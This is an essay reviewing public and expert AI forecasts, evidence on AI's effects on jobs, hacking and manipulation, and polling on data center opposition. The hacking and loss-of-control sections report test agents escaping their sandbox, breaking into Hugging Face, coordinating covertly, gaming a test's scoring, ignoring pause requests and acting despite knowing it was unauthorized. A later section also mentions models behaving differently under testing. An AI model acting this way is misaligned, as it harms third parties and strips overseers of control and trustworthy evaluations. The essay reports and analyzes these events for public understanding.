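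These dates may partly reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a historical tendency to predict that AGI is roughly 15 to 25 years away, and 2050 was 24 years away when the experts answered.

The closest comparable forecasts from the public are for a different milestone, AI that has experiences of its own. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public and AI researchers both gave 2050 as the median year. The public put the chance of it happening by 2034 at 30 percent, and the researchers put it at 25 percent. Each group guessed that the other would say 50 percent, so people may believe that experts expect dramatic change sooner than they do. These answers are only a rough guide to when people expect AGI, because an AI system could match human abilities without having any experiences.

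The public doesn't seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. Lay people in the German study were more inclined than the experts to expect AI smarter than humans within ten years. LEAP's public also favored a "rapid" scenario for 2030 slightly more than its experts did, with averages of 26 and 23 percent. In that scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

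That last result is weaker than it looks, because respondents estimated what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. A person could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as probabilities and revised its report after critics objected.

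The public seems to expect less AI progress than experts do when asked about something measurable, and about as much or more when asked about an extraordinary machine. People may think of the cars they see on the street when asked about ride-hailing, and of films when asked about superhuman intelligence.

### Slower progress but more worry

It seems odd that people who expect slower progress would worry more, since the experts associate faster progress with greater danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They put it at 10 percent if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow.

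The public in LEAP put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. Although the public expects less progress and fewer disasters than the experts do, it is also less likely to think AI will be good for the country.

One explanation is that people's worry comes from their values and has little to do with how fast AI progresses. An employer can already replace clerks with existing software, and a lonely teenager can come to depend on today's chatbots. The spring survey partly fits this explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 68.4 percent of experts and 66.7 percent of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. But 72.7 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared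 with 48.6 percent of the public.

On those two questions, the public expects about the same loss as experts do but a smaller gain. Someone who doubts that AI will produce many new drugs or scientific breakthroughs has less reason to put up with the harm it does, so expecting slow progress can make a person more negative about AI. The two groups disagree here about benefits and could still share the same values. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts and the public also prefer notably different policies, but people can want different policies because they expect different results.

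Alternatively, the public may foresee the kind of change AI will bring but get the date wrong. Their answer on 8-hour tasks fits this, since they expect AI to reach that milestone seven years later than the experts do. Their answer on disasters fits less well. The deadline of 2050 leaves plenty of time even if progress is slow, yet they thought such an event only about half as likely as the experts did. A forecast with no date, such as that AI will one day put most people out of work, can never be proved wrong.

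A less flattering explanation is that non-specialists' survey forecasts are mostly noise, because many of the people surveyed have rarely thought about the subject. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impacts with some frequency, although a majority were concerned about them. Members of the public in LEAP also disagree with one another more than the experts do. Differences between people account for 63 percent of the variation in the public's forecasts, compared with 51 percent for the experts.

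But random errors can't easily explain why the public's forecasts are usually on the slow side, because they should fall in both directions and mostly cancel out in the median of a thousand answers. Careless panelists don't seem to explain it either. Murphy and colleagues compared lay panelists who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

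Forecasts on other subjects also suggest that lay people make some of the same mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports error scores, where lower is better, for a general set of questions. The public's mean forecast scored 0.159, and its median, which is less sensitive to wild guesses, scored 0.145. The superforecasters' median scored 0.111, even though it combined about eight people per question and the public's combined 49. If the public's errors were independent, combining so many answers should have removed most of them.

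Many people therefore do seem to expect slow progress, and on the measures with results so far, they have been wrong. This is strong evidence that the public can't predict AI's course, but much weaker evidence about whether people are right to worry. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were about the near future and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So the experts' better forecasts of test scores don't show that they also judge AI's long-term dangers better.

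## Which public fears match what AI has been found to do?

Strong evidence now supports Americans' fear that AI will hack secure computer systems. Their fear for jobs has some support, mostly from what has happened to young workers, while their fear of extinction depends on an inference that experts dispute. People can be right about dangers like these even if they forecast AI progress badly, because they can notice that AI can break into a company's computers without knowing when it will pass a mathematics test.

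### Hacking

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was measuring the agents' hacking skills and used weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online, traded discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Later they gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. No human had directed any of these actions.

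The damage seems to have been limited. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. But Hugging Face said the agents carried out the whole intrusion. In earlier attacks, people had used AI for single steps, such as writing phishing emails.

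OpenAI has an interest in how this story sounds, but much of its account is embarrassing to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported missing several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the history of the preceding weeks rests mostly on OpenAI's word.

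One incident can't show how often AI agents will do this, or how much a criminal could achieve with the products on sale. Still, even the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, prominent skeptics of AI catastrophe, take hacking seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that attackers can use a new AI capability right away, while businesses have to reorganize their work before it changes much. They think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

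They also expect AI to help the defenders. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and security teams eventually used those tools to fix the flaws. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. AI helped the company detect the intrusion, but when its staff asked leading models to analyze the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work, so the company used a different model, GLM.

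### Jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from payroll records for millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign that AI has reduced employment across the economy. But they found a gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or help with many of the tasks. Employment in this group is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

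Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. That left the exposed occupations 19 percent behind the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Most of the adjustment also came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

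Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, as we would expect if AI were the cause. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. The correlation between occupations' rankings by AI exposure and by remote-work exposure was 0.77. A study that measures only one of these may therefore attribute the other's effect to it.

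They first analyzed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately. When they compared occupations two standard deviations apart (roughly the distance between construction carpenters and financial analysts, in their example), either kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found a similar shift away from junior workers in firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022.

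Lambert and Schindler explain this with a model in which a junior employee is partly an investment. The firm pays to train and supervise her now because she may become a valuable senior employee later. The value of a junior to the firm is

(yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + promotion rate + departure rate)

Suppose a senior is worth 100 to the firm and a junior brings in 10 more than she costs each year. Each year, 20 percent of juniors are promoted and 15 percent leave. With an interest rate of 5 percent, a junior is worth (10 + 20) ÷ 0.40 = 75. If juniors learn half as fast when working from home, the promotion rate drops to 10 percent and a junior is worth (10 + 10) ÷ 0.30, or about 67. In the model, firms hire juniors and seniors in proportion to their value when both cost the same to recruit, so the junior share of new hires would fall from 75 in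 175, or 43 percent, to 67 in 167, or 40 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how junior hiring could fall in office jobs even without AI.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that AI was the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because one counts the young people employed in each occupation, while the other measures the junior share of new hires and uses data that end in 2025. Remote work could have started the decline, and AI could be prolonging it.

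Other American data on AI and graduates are mixed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a national household survey, found that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates in more exposed occupations, but that the number of graduates working in those occupations and their hourly earnings rose too. The decline in employment was among young workers without a degree. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without a degree, whose work is less exposed to AI. This is reason to doubt that AI explains all of the weakness, but a general slowdown could hide a smaller effect of AI on graduates.

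The evidence from other countries is mixed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, cites national-level studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment, but also a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Freelancers were affected early, and four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. In the euro area, 15.1 percent of young people in the labor force were unemployed in early 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), but the European Central Bank cautions that there isn't yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to AI or remote work specifically.

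A large majority of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 10 or 20 years, and less than four years of data can't show whether they are right. So far, the evidence better matches workers' answers about their own jobs. Most don't fear losing them, and most don't seem to have lost them to AI.

### Inequality

It is harder to tell whether AI is making incomes more unequal. Researchers would need to know who gains from AI, who loses work, and what everyone would have earned without it. Most available studies instead measure how exposed occupations are to AI, and an exposed occupation may contain many people who never use it.

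Researchers can conclude little so far about AI's effect on wages. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares 22 broad groups of American occupations and finds that wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI, by 6.5 percentage points for each unit of its exposure score. But 3.9 of those points continue a trend from before ChatGPT. The other 2.7 are too uncertain to distinguish from chance, which is not surprising with only 22 groups.

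Even a clear effect on wages could be hard to interpret. Software developers and management consultants are among the workers most exposed to AI, while janitors are among the least. If AI slowed the growth of developers' pay, the pay gap between them and janitors would narrow. Inequality could still grow if the savings went to company owners, who don't appear in a comparison of occupations. Inequality between generations could also grow if experienced workers kept their jobs while young people struggled to get started.

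The question is also different in countries where fewer people do office work. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) uses a survey of 449,041 employed people in India to study how AI exposure relates to caste. The average Indian worker has an occupation that is much less exposed than the average occupation. Where exposed jobs are also the desirable ones, exposure is partly a sign of advantage, and the people AI threatens least may also benefit least from it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes related work on how some groups could adapt to losing their jobs much more easily than others, so two groups with the same exposure could end up with very different incomes.

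### Dependence and manipulation

Most Americans said in an ABC poll that there is a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested part of this fear in a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. Other students used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, which improved practice scores even more and largely removed the harm to exam scores.

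Relying on AI can therefore make people learn less, depending on how the product works. But the experiment covers one subject in one country, and failing to learn algebra is very different from being unable to make decisions. An adult who already has a skill might lose it slowly, or not at all.

The evidence on manipulation is stronger, at least in experiments. In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the models became more persuasive when developers trained or instructed them to be. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which supports the concern experts and the public share about inaccurate information.

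However, these participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, which most voters would have no reason to do. Voters would also hear from candidates, friends and other chatbots that disagree. The experiments show that AI can persuade people who listen to it, but they don't show that it has decided an election.

### Loss of control

The break-in at Hugging Face clearly meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions. It is less clear whether people could reliably correct or stop them.

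People at OpenAI were able to stop the agents once they understood what was happening, but that took 68 days from the first message. An agent left that message on the improvised board on May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8. On July 19, a security alert led to the investigation that uncovered the full extent of the activity. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible.

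The agents don't seem to have been trying to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI says the agents were trying too hard to pass a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some of which may have no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

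Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and did it anyway. One hesitated until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Most already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them. The intrusion did not improve their scores. The agents also interfered with one another and ignored requests to pause.

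The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. This evidence supports the fear that AI will sometimes escape its makers' control, though an agent that escapes temporarily is much less dangerous than one nobody can ever stop.

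### From a break-in to extinction

To wipe out humanity, AI agents would need far more power than they had in July. They would have to gain control of weapons, essential infrastructure or something equally dangerous, use it in a way that killed people everywhere, and keep anyone from stopping them in time. Nothing like that happened at Hugging Face, so anyone who cites the incident as evidence of extinction risk is extrapolating.

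There are serious reasons to extrapolate. The agents did harm without malice, by pursuing a goal someone had given them, so a catastrophe would not require an AI that hates people. They combined their efforts in a way nobody had planned, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models to have comparable abilities soon. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees in a post for Planned Obsolescence giving her personal view, and adds that it might be the last one we get. More capable agents might be better at hiding, she argues, and people then couldn't count on catching the next failure while it was still small.

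*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known reply. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should stay in control of, and expect it to change society over decades, since businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

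Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They think it is like the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements could settle which. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that nobody can measure in advance. In their view, the true risk of an AI catastrophe may be zero, and research could help to find out. That is a good reason for more research but less clearly a reason for calm, because most people would want to watch an asteroid with a 2 percent chance of hitting them.

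They argue that the risk may be zero because an AI would have to behave well in many small jobs before any organization trusted it with a large one. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run anything important. They think a system that pursues a single goal too literally would fail early, and would usually be more ineffective than dangerous. A cleverer system might pretend to behave until it had power, but they consider deception an engineering problem and think developers can test for it with AI's help.

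The events of July support some of this. The agents were often ineffective, they gained nothing from the break-in, and OpenAI shut them down. But they took access to Hugging Face rather than receiving it from OpenAI as a reward for good behavior, and they did so during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. The essay attributes AI's risks mainly to how people deploy it, so harm during development is a problem for its argument. The misbehavior also went on for weeks of continued testing before OpenAI shut the agents down.

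Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, blames the company instead. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate and hoping that at least one doesn't crash. He points out that millions of programmers use similar agents every day with few problems, so he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies continue as they are. He is confident that superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than people, is many innovations away. But that is another forecast, and experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Recklessness isn't a very comforting explanation either, because a company that took risks to do well on a test might take bigger ones for a more valuable prize.

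Some people accept only half of the "normal technology" argument. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their newer essay, agrees that AI's effects on employment will be slow. He is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can develop abilities that even its makers didn't expect.

The argument also gives no reason to dismiss the public's other fears. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, large job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe. An American who dismisses the *Terminator* films but worries about the oligarchy would agree. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell similarly writes that its argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

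### Supported, exaggerated or undecided

Most of these fears come in a modest version that the evidence supports and a stronger one that goes beyond it.

| Fear | Where the evidence stands | What would be an exaggeration today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will hack secure systems | Supported: agents have broken into a real company without human direction | Such attacks are already an everyday event |
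| AI will eliminate many jobs | Partly supported for young workers, with the cause in dispute; undecided for the long run | AI has already caused mass unemployment |
| People will depend on AI | Partly supported: students can learn less | People are already unable to decide for themselves |
| AI will mislead people | Supported in experiments; undecided for elections | Chatbots can talk anyone into anything |
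| AI will increase inequality | Undecided | Researchers have measured the increase |
| People will lose control of AI | Supported for temporary escapes; undecided for lasting ones | Nobody can stop today's agents |
| AI will destroy humanity | Undecided, and experts disagree about the odds | Extinction is almost certain |

Few polls ask people which version they have in mind. People who told Politico's pollsters that AI is almost certain to destroy humanity went well beyond the evidence if they meant it literally, but those who only call extinction a high risk may not have gone beyond it.

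### Dangers the public rarely names

Experts have also identified dangers that are missing from these accounts of public worries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the possibility that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, and the problem of models that behave differently when someone is testing them. Neither was among the five risks in ABC's write-up, the top concerns in Blue Rose's slides or the worries that the Minnesota trucker raised. Pollsters seldom offer either as an answer, so it is hard to know how many people would choose them.

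People may fear biological weapons without naming them. Some of those who told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI agents may have been thinking of terrorists. Under the psychometric model, people tend to fear risks that are deadly, involuntary and unfamiliar. An engineered disease is all three, so many more people would probably be afraid if they heard about the danger. Those who don't mention it are therefore more likely to lack information than to have judged the risk small.

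The size of this risk is in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make dangerous information easier to get. But an attacker would still have to buy materials, use specialized equipment and master techniques that people normally learn by practice. Governments could make those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Models that behave differently in tests are a less dramatic danger, but they could undermine the pause that many Americans want until someone can evaluate AI's safety. A model that can tell when it is being tested might pass and then behave differently in use, and the pause would end because of a misleading result. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. In the July incident, agents read about how the test worked and planned around what they believed its scoring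 system would check. They were trying to score better, not to look harmless, but both require a model to reason about the test itself.

People are unlikely to notice this kind of danger in their own lives. A parent can see that her son no longer writes his own essays, and a graduate knows how many employers have turned him down, but neither can see two AI agents exchanging messages on a server or tell whether a chatbot behaved better during a safety test than it normally does. Public concern is therefore likely to cover harms that reach ordinary people early more fully than others, and to miss dangers that only developers and testers can observe.

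### Why a match is not yet tracking

Someone who rates every danger in a poll as "high risk" would have been right about hacking, but her answers wouldn't help distinguish the real dangers from the others.

People in ABC's poll were most likely to call hacking a high risk and least likely to call extinction one, which roughly matches the evidence. But the poll followed months of news about runaway agents, so the ranking suggests that people noticed what happened rather than predicted it.

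Even then, Quinnipiac found that people's overall opinion of AI was about the same in September as in March, before the break-in. If that opinion tracked the danger closely, such a clear demonstration should have made it more negative. Perhaps the news didn't change their minds because they had already expected something like this.

Public fears may match AI's effects more closely when it comes to jobs. Since 2023, concern about AI has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64. This fits payroll data showing that young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell behind while experienced workers did not. If people were only repeating what they heard on the news, concern should have moved in the same direction in both age groups.

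But Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about work, and young people have other reasons to dislike AI, such as its effect on their schools. It is also disputed whether remote work caused the decline in junior hiring. If it did, young people are right that first jobs have become harder to find but may be wrong to blame AI. Their concern would then reflect the state of the job market, whether or not AI had affected it.

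## Is opposition to data centers opposition to AI?

Dislike of AI explains some of the opposition to data centers, but probably less than half. The dispute over data centers is the best available test of what people are resisting, because researchers can compare data centers with buildings unrelated to AI. General questions about AI don't allow this comparison.

### The size of the opposition

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area to support AI, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, notes that only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in the same survey. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

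The level of opposition depends on the question. In August, 46 percent of respondents opposed a new data center in their community and 26 percent supported one, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that ran the poll with the consulting firm Public First. More than a quarter of respondents took neither side, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey took one.

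Two polls from late 2025 differ even more. In November, 40 percent of 1,000 Americans supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed one, according to *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (Axios, 2026). In December, more than 60 percent of 2,247 registered voters opposed one in a survey for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), described in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026). Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, but the Caltech survey first told people how much water and electricity a large data center for training AI can use, which probably put some of them off.

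Negative views of data centers rose steeply in polls that repeated the same question. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that in Heatmap Pro surveys, opposition to a data center project near people's homes rose from 42 to 71 percent in nine months. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30 percent in January 2026 to 49 percent in August.

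### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

AI came up less often, and by two commentators' counts most opponents didn't mention it. *Data Center Madness Isn't About AI*, by the anonymous Substack writer Cremieux, reports that 14 percent of the opponents gave a negative view of AI and 13 percent gave a specific concern about it. Zac Hill, using the same results, attributes at most 41 percent of the opposition to anything related to AI.

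A checklist makes AI look more important. In May, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gives the shares:

- higher energy or water prices: 59 percent
- environmental harm: 50 percent
- job losses from AI or automation: 44 percent
- AI changing society for the worse: 37 percent
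- more local jobs: 27 percent
- more local tax revenue: 27 percent
- AI changing society for the better: 14 percent

Many people evidently do connect data centers with AI once someone mentions it. But people give any answer more often when they can pick it from a list. Only about a fifth of the data center opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned economic costs, while 59 percent of Verasight's respondents ticked higher prices. So the difference between the two surveys doesn't show that people were hiding a fear of AI behind their complaints about water.

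### Comparing data centers with other buildings

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute that tried to study opposition without relying on people's stated reasons. The institute randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. Each person saw only one facility, so they had no reason to rank it against the others. The warehouse was the most liked, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill.

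Participants also rated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for local benefits. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, and at the national level people rated them almost as beneficial as nuclear plants. When people wrote down their thoughts, one in three of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15 percent of those considering a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical. People also thought data center developers were the most likely of the four kinds of developer to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

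UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities in the report on their pros and cons, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. Maura Austin, who wrote the report, told Radio IQ that people who worry about AI taking their jobs are directing their resistance at data centers (*UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, 2026).

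The results don't establish that opposition to data centers is opposition to AI. They fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that people dislike a large building that brings their town few jobs. The experiment didn't include a data center without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other differences between a data center and a warehouse. Landfills did worse than data centers, so a facility can be unpopular without standing for a technology. With about 200 people per facility, differences of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

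Cremieux describes another experiment, by Searchlight, that suggests the opposition is about jobs. Opposition to a building five miles away was 39 percent for a warehouse, 54 percent for a data center and 69 percent for an automated factory with no workers. The factory may have drawn the most opposition because it would bring no jobs. But many people fear that AI will lead to workplaces like this, so the result doesn't rule out a fear of automation.

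Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the November poll, came to a different conclusion from the institute's. He concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) converts the poll's answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 as neutral. Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical facilities at 0.37 and automobile factories at 0.57, while warehouses scored 0.61. At that time, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to create long-term jobs.

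In Ansolabehere's analysis, people's expectations about the community's quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices. But asking about "quality of life" is close to asking for an overall opinion of the data center. Someone who dislikes AI could easily answer that a data center would make her town a worse place to live, so the finding doesn't explain why people hold the opinions they do. The poll also predates most of the rise in opposition.

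Mowshowitz is right that transmission lines poll badly even though they do little harm, but Americans don't oppose all construction. In ITIF's poll, 58 percent supported new housing in their community and 15 percent opposed it. Opposition was 23 percent for warehouses and 33 percent for power plants or other electrical infrastructure. Some of those people would presumably oppose a data center whatever its purpose. But opposition to data centers was twice as high as opposition to warehouses, so a dislike of large buildings can explain at most half of it.

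### Changing what the data center does

The most direct test is to keep the building and change its purpose. ITIF and Public First asked people whether the United States should build more of several things:

| Build more of this in America? | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% |
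| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Opposition was 9 points higher when the data center would train AI than when it would be used for banking and video. Among the youngest adults, the gap was 13 points (38 percent compared with 25). So AI makes data centers less popular, but it doesn't explain all of the opposition, because a quarter of Americans opposed the data centers for banking and video too. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of AI, since most people use online banking and could be reacting to a service they like.

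Cremieux estimates how much AI adds to opposition to data centers by comparing polls with different wording. After adjusting for date, about 65 percent of respondents oppose local data centers in polls that don't mention AI, compared with about 72 percent in polls that do. Cremieux concludes that AI adds only 6 to 8 points. But this is better understood as a minimum, because many people think of AI whenever they hear "data center". If everyone did, mentioning AI would make no difference, even if AI were the only reason for the opposition.

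*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports another poll, in which the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. It found that 57 percent would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, while 21 percent would allow it. Opposition fell to 38 percent when the data center came with AI safety guardrails, and the share who would allow it rose to 47 percent.

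The 19-point fall is weaker evidence that people are worried about AI than it looks, because "no rules" would make almost anything sound worse. Most people would oppose a new restaurant with no hygiene rules, and many would change their minds if it had to follow some, but that wouldn't show that hygiene was why they had objected to restaurants before. A fairer test would also offer people rules about water or electric bills and see whether AI rules won over more of them.

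Several of the organizations behind this evidence have an interest in the answer. Axios describes Milltown Partners, whose survey linked opposition to negative views of AI, as a global public affairs and communications firm. Companies have more reason to hire such a firm if their problem is AI's reputation. ITIF's president calls data centers essential infrastructure, and the University of Virginia's institute presents public opposition as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. The AI Policy Institute does research on advanced AI for policymakers, and its result supports the case for regulating AI. On the other side, Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate work, sponsored Cremieux's post and would benefit if the public were angry about water rather than AI. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the pollsters chose the questions, and here the choice of question can change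 the result by 20 points.

### Distance from home

Pew reported in April that living near a data center has little effect on people's views. Some commentators take this as proof that the opposition isn't about local harm. The August survey similarly found little difference between cities, suburbs and the countryside, with about 60 percent of Americans saying they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area.

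Many people don't know how close they live to a data center. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports Pew's estimate that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, and a Milltown survey in which only 23 percent of voters thought there might be one near their home. Just 8 percent were sure. If people can live near a data center without noticing it, it has probably done them little harm, but that doesn't tell us how they would react to a much larger one.

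Opposition to data centers rises the closer they are to home. In the latest results from the repeated polls that Cremieux collected, 51 percent opposed them in the country in general, 65 percent in their local area and 73.5 percent near their home. Cremieux argues that location shouldn't matter if AI is to blame. Concern about location is a good explanation for the 22 or so extra points near home, but not for the 51 percent who object even when the data center could be hundreds of miles away.

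A follow-up analysis by Caltech also suggests that many people want more than for data centers to be built elsewhere. In every state except Wyoming and Alabama, more respondents favored a statewide ban than opposed one. However, some didn't seem to realize that a wider ban would also stop a data center in their own county. The samples in small states must also have been tiny.

### Opposition that grew while views of AI stayed the same

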